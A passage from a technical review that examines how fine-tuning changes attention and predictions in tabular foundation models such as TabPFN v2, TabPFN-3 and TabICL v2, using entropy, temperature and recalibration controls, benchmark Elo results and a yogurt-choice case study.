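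Rubachev and colleagues first compare TabPFN v2 with retrieval models, which look up similar training rows and combine their labels. ModernNCA, a recent retrieval model, learns a distance between rows and gives closer rows more weight. Across datasets, TabPFN v2's improvements over the baseline network had a correlation of 0.89 with ModernNCA's, compared with 0.53 for MLP-PLR, a network that performs about as well as TabPFN v2 but doesn't retrieve rows. They take this as a sign that TabPFN v2 performs implicit retrieval. Two models can do well on the same tables by different methods, however, so the researchers then examined the attention weights.

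For each test row, they recorded the weight w_i that the last layer gives to each of the N training rows. They then used these weights to average the training labels:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,y_i$$

For classification, they added up the attention weights of the rows in each class and scored the result against the true label as if it were the model's prediction. This calculation uses no later part of the network, so the score measures how well the attention weights alone pick out rows with similar labels. If fine-tuning improves the weights, the result should become more accurate.

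| Dataset and metric | Model, frozen | Model, tuned | Weighted average, frozen | Weighted average, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, error | 0.398 | 0.382 | 0.473 | 0.407 |
| Pol, error | 4.830 | 2.801 | 6.845 | 3.165 |
| Adult, accuracy | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.872 |

The weighted average improved on all three datasets, and Rubachev and colleagues report the same for the other three. It also moved closer to the model's own score. The gap shrank from 2.0 to 0.4 on Pol and disappeared on Adult. These values come from a single seed, but the seed probably matters little for the model's own gains. On Pol, the tuned model's error averaged 2.64 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.12, which is small compared with the drop in error of about 2. Rubachev and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds for the weighted averages.

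On Pol and Adult, the tuned weighted average is better than the frozen model's full prediction. The tuned weights therefore contain information about the target that the frozen model did not use well. On California, the tuned average has an error of 0.407, still worse than the frozen model's 0.398, so the frozen model evidently compensated for its poor last-layer weights in some other way. Fine-tuning improved the average by 14% but the model by only 4%, so much of the improvement in the weights may have duplicated what other parts of the network already did.

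A more basic difficulty is that accurate weights may be a result of a good prediction and not its cause. The last layer computes its query from the output of the earlier layers. If that output already contains a nearly final price estimate of 300,000 for a house, the last layer could attend to training houses that sold for about 300,000. The weighted average of their prices would be accurate even if the rest of the network didn't use it, so the test has the same limitation as a probe. Any improvement in the earlier layers would then also improve this average.

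### Entropy of the attention weights

Rubachev and colleagues also measured how concentrated the last-layer weights are, using normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\ln w_i$$

H is 1 when all training rows get the same weight and 0 when one row gets all the weight. On California, Adult and Diamond, fine-tuning lowered H for 80 to 100% of the test rows. On Churn, the distribution hardly changed. On House and Pol, H rose for roughly 70 to 80% of the test rows, so attention became more diffuse for most of them.

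To compare the change in entropy with the change in error, Rubachev and colleagues then sorted the test rows from the largest fall in entropy to the largest rise and plotted a smoothed curve of the change in squared error or log loss. On every dataset except Churn, the rows with the largest falls in entropy improved the most. This was true even on House and Pol, where such rows were a minority, and the many rows with more diffuse attention contributed much less to the gain. From this, they conclude that fine-tuning helps mainly by focusing the model on the most relevant examples. They acknowledge that Churn doesn't fit this account, since its weighted average improved without any clear change in entropy.

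The link between entropy and error is a correlation across test rows, with the same weakness as the weighted average. If fine-tuning improved the earlier layers and so made some rows easier to predict, attention for those rows could have become more concentrated as a result. On the two classification datasets, the error is log loss, so the curve also combines improvements in the answers with changes in confidence alone.

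Entropy also doesn't show whether sharper weights are better, because it depends only on the sizes of the weights and not on which rows receive them. Suppose a house is worth 300,000 and four training houses sold for 290,000, 320,000, 150,000 and 100,000. With attention logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weighted average is about 269,000 and H is 0.76. Reversing the logits to 0, 0, 1 and 2 lowers the average to about 145,000, but H is still 0.76.

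### Could one attention temperature explain the results?

In the same example, doubling the original four logits raises the average from 269,000 to 288,000 and lowers H to 0.37. Attention becomes more concentrated and the prediction more accurate, although the houses keep the same order of relevance. We would therefore expect a better weighted average and lower entropy even if fine-tuning had only multiplied the attention logits by a constant. That would still be a change inside the model, but a much simpler one than learning a better measure of similarity.

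The results for House and Pol count against this explanation. If β is the factor that multiplies a test row's attention logits s, the entropy before normalisation changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta}=-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_w(s)$$

where the variance uses the attention weights themselves. It can't be negative, so increasing β lowers the entropy for every test row and decreasing β raises it for every test row, except where all logits are equal and nothing changes. A single factor in the last layer can't raise the entropy for 70 to 80% of rows and lower it for the others.

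This argument holds for each attention head separately, but the average over several heads can become more diffuse if sharpening concentrates them on different rows. It also requires that the factor apply only to the last layer. If fine-tuning sharpened attention in an earlier layer, the representations that reach the last layer would change, and the entropy of the last layer's attention could move in either direction. DiagScale, which has a separate multiplier for each head and dimension, can even change how the training rows rank by attention weight.

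Fine-tuning could also change the sharpness of attention separately for each test row. Scaling one row's query vector scales all its attention logits by the same factor, so a model that learned longer queries for some rows and shorter ones for others would produce the mixed pattern found on House and Pol. The order of the training rows would again stay the same. Mixed changes in entropy therefore rule out a single global temperature in the last layer, but they don't prove that the model has learned a better ordering.

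Rubachev and colleagues could have fitted β to the frozen attention logits on validation data, recalculated the weighted average and compared it with the tuned one, but they did not report this simple control. On California, the frozen average has an error of 0.473 and the tuned one 0.407. If the best β brought the frozen error down to about 0.41, sharper weights would be enough to explain the improvement. If the error stayed near 0.47, fine-tuning must have changed which rows the model treats as similar. A value in between would split the improvement between these two explanations, as the recalibration test does for outputs. For a fair comparison, the tuned weights would need their own fitted β.

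An even simpler measure would not depend on temperature. For each test row, one could take the ten training rows with the largest attention logits and calculate how far their labels are from the test row's true label. Multiplying the logits by a positive number would select the same ten rows, even if the number differed between test rows. If the selected rows had closer labels after fine-tuning, the ordering would have improved.

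Results from the frozen model suggest that such controls could matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* tried to reproduce TabPFN v2's classifications from distances between its internal representations. The five nearest neighbours gave the same answer as the model for only 56% of test rows. Weighting all rows by distance, with a fitted temperature, raised agreement to 84%. The two methods differ in more than the temperature, but the comparison shows that a poorly scaled similarity measure can look much less informative than it is.

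### Where the frozen model makes its prediction

The weighted-average test also assumes that attention between rows produces the prediction. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* tests this by changing the frozen model's attention. The study numbers TabPFN v2's twelve layers from 0 to 11, and Rubachev and colleagues took their weights from the last, layer 11. In the classification model, attention between rows is sharpest at layer 9. Giving all training rows equal weight there reduced accuracy from 0.874 to 0.488, about the same as always guessing the most common class.

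A vote among the training labels, weighted by attention at layer 9, also reproduces much of the model's behaviour. Over 49 datasets, the vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's. The correlation was highest with two classes, at 0.93, and fell to 0.80 with ten. All the classification datasets in the fine-tuning experiments have two classes, the case where the retrieval account works best. The vote's accuracy was 0.804, compared with 0.854 for the model, so even in the frozen model the attention weights omit some of the information used in the prediction.

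The feed-forward layers account for part of what they leave out. In one of the study's tables, zeroing the output of any one of these layers reduced classification accuracy to 0.415, so attention at layer 9 is necessary but not sufficient. The damage appears much smaller in another table from the same study, where removing the feed-forward layer in block 0 lowered accuracy by 48 percentage points, removing the one in block 5 or 6 lowered it by about 20, and removing any of the others lowered it by less than 10.

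The second experiment used a partly different set of datasets and retrained a linear probe at layer 9 after each removal. A new probe can adapt to damage that the model's later layers can't handle, which may explain some of the difference. But a probe at layer 9 shouldn't respond to changes in blocks 10 and 11, so retraining can't explain the drops of 1.5 and 2.9 points listed for them. The only finding the two tables share is that the model depends heavily on the first block, which has little to do with a late vote over labels.

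The evidence that the model predicts by taking an attention-weighted average of labels is weaker for regression. Making the attention weights equal at layer 9 reduced R², the share of variance explained, from 0.789 to 0.585, while removing a feed-forward layer reduced it to about zero. Attention is also more diffuse in the regression model, with an entropy of about 3.8 at layer 9 compared with 1.76 in classification, so equalising the weights removes less information. Four of the six datasets in the fine-tuning analysis, including California and Pol, are regression tasks, and on these the model probably relies more on steps other than a weighted average of labels.

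The choice of the last layer is also a problem. For a context of 800 rows, an entropy of 1.76 corresponds to a normalised value of about 0.26. In the histograms by Rubachev and colleagues, last-layer values for Adult and Churn lie mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the classification model selects a few rows at layer 9 and spreads its attention more widely by layer 11. A vote based on layer 11 still matches the model's predictions well, as we'd expect if the last layer's attention reflects an answer already formed at layer 9. However, a second round of selection at layer 11 would look similar.

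Averages over heads can hide further differences. At layer 9, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* compared each of the six heads' votes with the model's output. On a dataset of liver patients, one head's vote correlated with the output at 0.99 and another's at −0.62. The second head gives weight to rows with the opposite label, perhaps because later steps use them for contrast. Removing any single head at this layer lowered performance by at most 3.9 points, so the heads share the work or can replace one another. If the weighted average improves after fine-tuning, all heads may have improved, or one misleading head may have changed while the rest stayed the same.

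The study also tested the voting account by flipping the labels of the 15% of context rows that were most central, meaning closest to many other rows. This should hurt a model that votes over neighbours. TabPFN v2 lost 3.9 points of accuracy, compared with 2.8 for a neural network trained on the same corrupted table. But XGBoost, which doesn't compare rows with one another at prediction time, lost 4.8. This test therefore adds little to the much stronger evidence from equalising the weights.

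### Other models, other mechanisms

TabICLv2, which is slightly more accurate than TabPFN v2, appears to learn from context differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* found that the best attention vote for TabICLv2 had an accuracy of only 0.470. Averaging the final representations of the training rows in each class and choosing the class whose average was nearest to the test row gave 0.854, close to the model's own 0.864. Equalising the attention weights in the first or last of its twelve in-context layers lowered accuracy by about 2 points or less, but equalising them in all twelve lowered it by 29. If fine-tuning improved TabICLv2, the weighted-average test might show nothing, because the model doesn't keep its prediction in a form that the test can detect.

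*Row-Attention Extracts, Column-Attention Projects* (Aßmann) describes a third arrangement, in a model called ConTextTab. The task was to classify points on a plane by which side of a straight line they were on, with the line at a different angle in each table. Activation patching showed that attention between rows extracts the direction and position of the line in the first layer, using all twelve heads. Attention between columns then determines which side of the line the test point is on, and the last three of the twelve layers account for 0.588 of the causal effect. The rows supply the parameters of a rule rather than votes for an answer, and the model applies the rule in a separate step. Fine-tuning such a model could improve either step, but only the first involves attention between rows.

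In the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, the location of the important computation can also depend on the task. Gupta and colleagues ablated the model's heads for attention between features. On the a·b + c task, one head had a peak effect of 0.076 standard deviations, at layer 0, about five times the largest effect of either of the other two heads. On a second task, where the target is the square of the sum of 50 features, the same head mattered most and its peak effect was almost the same size, at 0.074, but it occurred at layer 16.

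Comparing the same layer before and after fine-tuning could miss a shift of this kind. If the decisive step moved from layer 9 to layer 10, the attention weights at layer 9 might look worse even though the model still selected rows in the same way. Gupta and colleagues can't say what determines which layer the step occurs in, and they didn't study attention between rows. Still, their result is a reason to test attention at every layer, which Rubachev and colleagues did not do.

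### What probes find inside TabPFN v2

Probes suggest that TabPFN v2 can compute an answer from a row's features as well as look for similar rows. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* gave the regression model tables whose target was again a·b + c. A linear probe could recover the product a·b from the middle layers, and the signal faded towards the end of the network. The final answer was readable from layer 5 onwards. A model that only averaged the labels of similar rows would not obviously have to compute the product.

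The researchers also applied the model's own output step to each intermediate layer, a technique known as the logit lens. This gave the right answer only from about layer 8, so for these simple tasks the answer was present several layers before the output step could read it. This supports the concern that last-layer attention may follow an existing answer, at least on clean synthetic tables. On real classification datasets, however, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that the accuracy of a linear probe stayed near 0.47 up to layer 8 and jumped to 0.78 at layer 9, where attention is sharpest. Together, these results suggest that the layer where the answer appears varies with the problem.

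Another experiment in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* is directly relevant to comparing frozen and tuned models. The researchers created many tables with targets of the form αx + βy, each with different coefficients. They ran the model separately on each table and trained a single probe to recover α and β from the activations, but it failed. When they combined the tables into one, with an extra column indicating which coefficients applied, a new probe succeeded from about layer 6. This result is partly ambiguous because the probe may have learned to recognise which coefficient pair applied without reading the values themselves.

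The failure suggests that the model's internal format for a coefficient depends on the context table. A probe trained on the frozen model may therefore fail on the tuned one only because fine-tuning changed the format, even if both models compute the same thing. Training a new probe for each model would avoid this error but could hide a real problem, since a new probe may read information that the later layers can no longer use.

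### Changing attention without changing weights

Gupta and colleagues found another sign that TabPFN models represent each task in a form that depends on the context. In language models, adding a fixed vector to the activations can often steer behaviour. The researchers calculated such vectors for TabPFN-2.5 on one set of rows and added them to the activations for other rows. This hardly reduced the error at any of the places they tried. They attribute this to the model representing a task through patterns of attention over the context rather than through a stable direction. The finding is preliminary because it comes from a single task.

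Changing the attention weights of a frozen model has worked better. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) used a causal graph of the variables to bias the attention of a frozen TabPFN v2. This raised ROC AUC by an average of 0.011 on synthetic data where the test distribution differed from the training distribution, and by 0.029 when the validation data had the same kind of shift as the test data. The gain was larger with a more complete version of the true graph and disappeared with a random graph.

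A temperature applied to the final prediction could not have raised this score, so the change in attention improved the ranking. The random graph result also makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of attention would have helped. The experiment concerns relations among variables more than similarity among rows, and the gain is small. But it shows that better-directed attention can improve a frozen TabPFN v2, and the retrieval account of fine-tuning depends on this kind of effect.

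A researcher could use the same approach to test that account directly, by running the frozen and tuned versions of TabPFN v2 on the same table and replacing the frozen model's attention weights with the tuned model's, leaving everything else in place. If the error on California fell most of the way from 0.398 to 0.382, the changed attention weights would be enough to explain the gain. Doing this separately at layers 9 and 11 would show whether the last layer matters, and putting the frozen attention weights into the tuned model would show whether the gain depends on the changed weights. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the tuned attention weights may need the tuned values to be useful.

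## Small attention updates in TabPFN-3, TabICL v2 and TabFM

Rubachev and colleagues compared attention before and after fine-tuning but did not test whether changing attention is enough to produce the gain. Ning and colleagues came closer to testing this by training very small parts of attention in three newer models. In TabPFN-3, training about 13,000 multipliers on the queries improved predictions as much as updating all 58.3 million weights, so a change in attention is sufficient for a gain of that size. It is less clear whether the change does more than sharpen or flatten attention. On the datasets Ning and colleagues examined most closely, much of the gain also came from attention that summarises columns, before the model compares any rows.

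### The sweep of 25 updates

The experiments use TabArena, whose 51 datasets Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected by hand from 1,053 used in earlier benchmarks. They kept only tables where a random split into training and test rows makes sense, so the results concern fine-tuning without any shift in the data. Three-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times on small datasets and three times on the rest, gives 816 evaluations per method.

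TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. Two methods play a match on each split, and the one with the lower error wins. The ratings R are then fitted so that

$$P(m\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_m)/400}}$$

Ning and colleagues added one fine-tuned model at a time to a fixed field of 68 methods and measured its Elo lead over the published TabPFN-3 default. The scale gives a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000, and a lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 25 points over the TabPFN-3 default corresponds to winning 53.6% of matches against it. Elo depends on how often a method wins, not by how much, so the table also gives the average change in error.

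| Trained part of TabPFN-3 | Elo gain | Change in error | Runs that kept the frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-scaling modules (SoftScale) | +26 | −0.62% | 32% |
| All weights | +25 | −0.64% | 36% |
| Query and key matrices | +22 | −0.54% | 35% |
| Value and output matrices | +19 | −0.38% | 39% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +15 | −0.48% | 38% |
| Decoder and output head | +2 or less | −0.07% | 52% |

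The last column reflects a safeguard in which each run sets aside some training rows for validation and returns the pretrained weights if no epoch beats them on those rows. Full fine-tuning returned the pretrained weights in 297 of its 816 evaluations. If those evaluations contributed no improvement, the others improved by roughly 1% on average.

LoRA with rank 4 had the largest average reduction in error of the 25 settings, at 0.70%, but several others had a higher Elo. The 95% interval for that reduction runs from 0.16% to 1.33%, so LoRA's lead over the other settings may be due to chance.

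The Elo gains are also slightly overstated, because Ning and colleagues chose each learning rate using the same 51 datasets on which they measured the gains. When they chose the rate on about 40 datasets and measured the gain on the rest, full fine-tuning gained about 21 points instead of 25. They tried no learning rate above 0.0001, and SoftScale did best at that limit, so some other small components may have scored poorly only because they needed a higher rate.

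### From query scaling to DiagScale

SoftScale trains modules that TabPFN-3 adopted from TabICL v2. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) designed them in *TabICLv2* to counter attention fading, the flattening of attention as the context grows. Suppose one relevant row has an attention logit of 5 and all others have 0. The relevant row gets a weight of 0.60 among 100 other rows, but only 0.015 among 10,000. Doubling the logits then raises the weight to 0.69. An earlier method, SSMax, makes this kind of correction by changing only the temperature of each attention head. It multiplies the head's logits by s log n, where n is the number of training rows and s is a number learned for that head.

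Qu and colleagues gave every dimension of the query its own factor instead. In the notation of Ning and colleagues, the scaled query is

$$\tilde q=q\odot s(n)\odot g(q)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and n is the number of keys in the attention step. A small network computes the scale s(n) from log n. Another computes the gate g(q) from the query itself, with values between 0 and 2.

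To find out which factor matters for fine-tuning, Ning and colleagues trained the two networks separately on three datasets: house prices, a property of proteins, and bankruptcies of Polish companies. The table shows the gain from training each network alone as a share of the gain from training both.

| Dataset | Only s(n) trained | Only g(q) trained |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 96.7% | 9.2% |
| Protein | 92.8% | 16.0% |
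| Bankruptcy | 106.2% | 8.1% |

For a fixed context size, s(n) gives the same vector for every query in a module. A correction that doesn't depend on which row the model is predicting could therefore produce nearly all of the gain.

DiagScale learns such a correction directly. It freezes all the pretrained weights and changes each attention logit to

$$A_\delta(q,k)=q^\top\big(I+\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\big)k=\sum_i(1+\delta_i)\,q_ik_i$$

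where q is the query after its pretrained scaling. The vector δ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the frozen model. In TabPFN-3's regression model, the 24 blocks of the in-context stage have 512 multipliers each and three earlier modules have 128 each, for a total of 12,672. The classification model has another 384 in its decoder.

If every entry of δ equals the same number c, the logit becomes (1 + c)q·k, so δ only changes the attention temperature. Unequal entries can also change the order of the logits. Suppose the products of an applicant's query and the key of past loan A are 2.0 in one dimension and 0 in another, while those for loan B are 1.0 and 0.9. The logits are then 2.0 for A and 1.9 for B. With δ = (0.2, 0.2), they become 2.40 and 2.28, so A still has the higher logit. With δ = (−0.2, 0.2), they become 1.60 and 1.88, so B has the higher logit. DiagScale can therefore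 change which rows receive the most attention, but it can also succeed without doing so.

### Results on the three models

Ning and colleagues compared DiagScale with full fine-tuning on TabPFN-3, TabICL v2 and TabFM, a model from Google Research with 1.65 billion parameters.

| Model | Multipliers | Elo, DiagScale | Elo, full | Error, DiagScale | Error, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12,672 | +26 | +25 | −0.73% | −0.64% |
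| TabICL v2 | 7,296 | +82 | +77 | −1.60% | −1.30% |
| TabFM | 53,760 | +20 | +28 | −0.29% | −0.32% |

About 9 points of each TabICL v2 gain come from different inference settings, because the frozen model in these experiments is already rated that much higher than the published default. Both methods still help this model the most. Choosing a different model can matter more than either method, since frozen TabFM is rated 1792, while TabPFN-3 with DiagScale is rated 1682.

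DiagScale changes the error on a typical dataset very little, with a median change of −0.08% on TabPFN-3, −0.27% on TabICL v2 and +0.01% on TabFM. On TabPFN-3, five datasets account for 56% of all of DiagScale's reductions in error, and five account for 59% of those from full fine-tuning. DiagScale has the better average on that model but beats full fine-tuning on only 21 of the 51 datasets.

The two methods tend to help on the same datasets. Across the three models, the rank correlation between their reductions in error ranges from 0.69 to 0.89, which suggests that they correct many of the same weaknesses in the frozen model. Part of the correlation could arise because both reductions are measured against the same frozen model's error. If that model does unusually badly on some splits by chance, both methods will appear to help. Averaging over 9 or 30 splits reduces this effect.

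Two methods can also correct the same weakness in different ways. A useful comparison would be the correlation between full fine-tuning and training only the feed-forward layers. If that correlation were as high as DiagScale's, then DiagScale's would show which datasets leave room for improvement, but not that full fine-tuning works through attention.

### Does training do more than change the temperature?

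Ning and colleagues tested whether SoftScale training is just an adjustment of attention temperature. Let b be a module's scale vector before training and Δb the learned change. They calculated

$$\lvert\cos(\Delta b,b)\rvert=\frac{\lvert\Delta b\cdot b\rvert}{\lVert\Delta b\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

If training multiplied every entry of b by 1.1, Δb would be 0.1b and the cosine between Δb and b would be 1. A change in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to b when there are many dimensions. Its expected absolute cosine with b is about √(2/(πD)) in D dimensions, which is 0.035 for the 512 entries of an in-context block and 0.071 for the 128 entries of an earlier module.

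They averaged the cosines within each group of modules, giving more weight to modules that changed more. They then rescaled the result so that 0 means no more alignment than a random change and 1 means a pure change of temperature:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\bar c-r}{1-r}$$

Here c̄ is the average cosine and r is the random baseline. The index ranged from 0.018 to 0.241. Even the highest value corresponds to a cosine below 0.3. In a module with that cosine, less than a tenth of the squared length of Δb lies along b. Ning and colleagues conclude that training mainly reorients the scale vectors, changing the relative importance of their dimensions.

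This is good evidence against one uniform factor per module, but it doesn't rule out one factor per head, because a module's scale vector covers all its heads. Suppose there are eight heads with equally long parts of b, and training sharpens five by 10% and flattens three by 10%. The cosine is then (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25 and the index is about 0.22, even though the order of the rows is unchanged in every head. Calculating the cosine within each head would settle whether each has its own factor.

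The index also measures the length of a change, not its effect. Suppose b has 100 equal entries and each dimension contributes 0.05 to an attention logit of 5. Increasing every entry by 10% raises the logit by 0.5. Randomly raising or lowering each entry by 10% gives a Δb of the same length but typically moves the logit by only 0.05, because most of the changes cancel out. In real attention the contributions have both signs, and gradient descent doesn't choose its changes at random, so the contrast will usually be smaller. Still, a uniform component that makes up a small part of Δb could account for a large share of the effect.

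The most direct test would be to train only one number per module (27 in the regression model, 28 in the classification model) and see how much of DiagScale's gain remains. Ning and colleagues report neither this baseline nor one with a single number per head. The closest available evidence comes from pretraining. Qu and colleagues built a task that required finding one relevant example among up to 15,000 irrelevant ones. Their version with a factor for every dimension kept 100% accuracy, while SSMax, which has one factor per head, became much less accurate in the largest contexts. The extra factors can therefore be useful, but this result doesn't show that fine-tuning on ordinary tables needs them.

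### The random-direction control

TabPFN-3 processes each feature separately in a column stage before it compresses the rows and compares them. According to Prior Labs, this stage summarises the values in each column using 128 learned vectors, called inducing points. The scaling modules are in the column stage, the in-context stage and the classification decoder.

Ning and colleagues trained the scaling modules on each of the three diagnostic datasets and then altered only those in the column stage. In some runs they added a random change of the same size as the learned one, with five random draws per dataset.

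| Scaling weights in the column stage | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|
| Trained, with a random change added | 98.0–100.6% |
| Pretrained, with a random change added | 13.2–54.0% |
| Pretrained | 8.5–56.6% |

A random change of the same size doesn't reproduce the gain from the learned one, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the gain. But the control can't distinguish reorientation from a change of temperature, because random changes would also fail to reproduce a uniform rescaling. The top row also shows that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, since a random change as large as the learned one did almost no harm.

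The bottom row is more informative about where the gain comes from. Resetting the column stage removed 43% to 92% of it. The DiagScale result also suggests that much of the gain comes from this stage. When Ning and colleagues trained only the 384 multipliers in that stage, they recovered 75% to 83% of the gain from SoftScale.

In the loan example, column-stage attention affects how the model summarises the incomes of all past applicants, and doesn't directly determine which of them count as similar to the new one. Better summaries could still make the later comparison of rows more accurate, so the retrieval account of TabPFN v2 might hold indirectly. But the success of a small attention update is not in itself evidence that the model has learned to select better rows.

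### How far the results count against output scaling

Attention temperature is different from output scaling, so even an index of 1 would not have meant that fine-tuning only corrected the model's confidence. The evidence on output scaling comes from the benchmark scores.

Full fine-tuning of TabPFN-3 lowered the error on 37 datasets. At most 21 of these are multiclass or regression datasets, so at least 16 of the 30 two-class datasets must have improved in ROC AUC, which a temperature on the final prediction can't change. But 16 is only about half of the two-class datasets, and that many could improve by chance.

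The datasets with large gains provide stronger evidence. To choose learning rates for TabFM, Ning and colleagues picked five datasets based on how much full fine-tuning had improved the other two models on them. Three of the five are two-class tasks: predicting whether drivers accept a coupon, whether a hazelnut spread is contaminated, and whether a company goes bankrupt. The gains on these three are improvements in ranking, which scaling the final output couldn't have produced.

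The weak result for the decoder and output head is also indirect evidence against output scaling, since training them should correct much of any misplaced confidence. The evidence is only indirect because the head has 5.7 million weights and may overfit where a single temperature would not.

The diagnostic experiments on the scaling modules lack this protection because they measure RMSE on the house and protein datasets and log loss on the bankruptcy dataset, and output scaling can improve both metrics. Training s(n) alone recovers 93 to 106% of the gain, but some of that gain may come from better calibration, and the recalibration test would show how much. Two of the three datasets, houses and bankruptcy, are also among the five picked for their gains from fine-tuning, so they may not be typical.

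The cosines and the random-direction control describe training in which only the scaling modules can change. When all weights are trainable, fine-tuning may lower the error through other parts of the model, such as the feed-forward layers. Training only the inducing points lowers the error by 0.28%, and training only the embeddings lowers it by 0.23%. DiagScale therefore shows that changing attention can produce the gain, but not that full fine-tuning produces it that way.

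### Redirecting attention with a different objective

Changing the training objective can have a much larger effect than changing which weights are trained. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) study datasets where some groups of people are rare among the training rows. They estimate groups by clustering the model's representations, and their robust objective gives the most weight to the groups with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy in the group where the model does worst, averaged over five datasets. The frozen model scores 47.94%.

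| Trained part of TabPFN-3 | Ordinary objective | Robust objective |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter at the input | 45.45% | 66.64% |
| Everything except the decoder | 48.39% | 68.92% |
| All weights | 48.00% | 68.98% |
| Decoder | 48.68% | 71.93% |
| Query scaling in the decoder | 47.34% | 72.57% |

Under the robust objective, every update gains at least about 19 points over the frozen model. The smallest update, which trains only 8,320 weights, does best. These weights belong to a network that computes its factors from the query, so the network appears to correspond to the gate g. Under the ordinary objective, the same network gains nothing, which is consistent with Ning and colleagues' finding that training g alone achieves little. A component may therefore contribute little to ordinary fine-tuning because the frozen model already suits that objective, rather than because the component has little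 influence on predictions.

Kim and colleagues also measured attention in a simulation where two majority groups each made up 45% of the training rows and two minority groups 5% each. After training with the robust objective, the median share of attention that minority test rows gave to their own group rose from 0.23 to 0.56. For majority rows, it fell from 0.97 to 0.64. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so the change in predictions came from this shift in the decoder's attention.

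A single attention temperature is unlikely to have produced both shifts. Flat attention would give each group attention in proportion to its share of the training rows, 0.45 for a majority group and 0.05 for a minority one. Flattening could therefore explain the fall for majority rows, but it would normally reduce the minority share too. Query scaling can evidently redirect attention to different rows when the objective rewards it.

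Part of the accuracy gain on the real datasets may come from a shift in the decision threshold. Kim and colleagues define each group in these datasets by an attribute and a label, so everyone in a group has the same correct answer. If the worst group consists of people with high incomes whom the model often classifies as low earners, lowering the threshold for predicting a high income will raise that group's accuracy. An output intercept can do this without any change in attention. DistPFN, an existing correction for shifts in class frequencies, reached only 46.60%, but it isn't designed to protect the worst group. Fitting an intercept to the frozen model's outputs under the same robust objective would show how much of the 25-point gain comes from moving the threshold.

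## Tabular cases where fine-tuning moves the probabilities

A shifted decision threshold might explain part of the accuracy gain that Kim and colleagues found, and similar doubts apply to studies that look only at a tuned model's predictions. Some of these studies score probabilities and top predictions separately, which partly shows how much fine-tuning does beyond correcting confidence. Almost none compare fine-tuning with a simple correction of the frozen model's outputs.

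### Predicting which yogurt people buy

*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* uses purchase records from 98 consumers who chose among four yogurt brands. Each brand on offer is a row that lists its price and whether it was advertised in a newspaper. TabPFN-2.5 scores each row, and each score is divided by the total for the four brands to get a choice probability. The test set is each consumer's last three purchases, which gives 294 predictions. Log-likelihood is the average log of the probability the model gave the brand that was bought, so higher is better. The hit rate is the share of purchases where that brand had the highest probability.

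| Information given to the model | Log-likelihood, frozen | Log-likelihood, tuned | Hit rate, frozen | Hit rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All consumers pooled, no identity | −1.124 | −1.105 | 0.469 | 0.442 |
| Separate context for each consumer | −0.721 | −0.716 | 0.755 | 0.735 |
| Pooled, with consumer identity | −0.686 | −0.679 | 0.752 | 0.762 |
| Pooled, with identity and price ranks | −0.720 | −0.683 | 0.728 | 0.769 |

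In the first row, the tuned model gives better probabilities but picks the right brand 130 times, down from 138 before tuning. Since its top guesses didn't improve, the gain probably comes from better-calibrated confidence. The study describes the gains in the first two rows as modest calibration gains.

Output scaling can't fully explain the change, however. Applying the same increasing function to all four scores leaves the same brand on top, so fine-tuning must have reordered the brands on at least eight purchases. Better ordering below the top may also have improved the likelihood. Suppose the brand that one consumer bought falls from 0.40 to 0.38 and loses first place to a close rival, while the brand that another consumer bought rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and stays third. The model has one fewer hit, but its log-likelihood goes up, because doubling a small probability outweighs a slight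 drop in a large one. The second change could reflect a better estimate of that consumer's preferences.

The recalibration test would show how much of the difference between −1.124 and −1.105 is due to calibration, but the study doesn't include it. Some consumers have only five recorded purchases, so using three for testing leaves little data for fitting a temperature. One solution is to fit the temperature on the test purchases of half the consumers, apply it to the other half, and swap the halves. This has to be done for both the frozen and the tuned model.

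In the specification with price ranks, fine-tuning a single model had different effects on its predictions for consumers with short and long purchase histories. It added 12 hits overall, 11 of them among the 31 consumers with ten or fewer recorded purchases. Log-likelihood for this group rose from −1.033 to −0.993. For the other 67 consumers, it rose by almost as much, from about −0.576 to −0.541, but hits only went from 165 to 166. Fine-tuning seems to have supplied information about typical buyers where histories were short, as the study suggests. Where histories were long, the gain looks more like a correction of confidence.

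In the published figures for the 13 consumers with more than 40 purchases, the frozen model picked the right brand in 37 of 39 cases, with a log-likelihood of −0.370. Fine-tuning left the number of hits at 37 and raised the log-likelihood to −0.332. A crude rule that always gives the frozen model's top guess a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the other three brands would score −0.26, better than the tuned model. Any fixed probability from 0.85 to 0.99 would also beat the tuned model. Correcting the frozen model's output probabilities would therefore have been enough for this group, although 39 purchases with two misses are a small sample.

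Even the full set of 294 purchases is small for differences of this size. A net loss of eight hits could easily be chance if, for example, fine-tuning gained 16 hits and lost 24. Log-likelihood can also depend on a few people. When the study compared the newer TabPFN v2.6 with a hierarchical Bayesian model, five of the 98 consumers accounted for about 91% of the difference in log-likelihood.

### Six models on three benchmarks

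*Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* covers far more data: 155 datasets from the TALENT benchmark, 63 from OpenML-CC18 and 27 from TabZilla. It compares four ways of using a model:

- the frozen model
- meta-learning, which repeatedly splits the training rows into a labelled context and rows to predict
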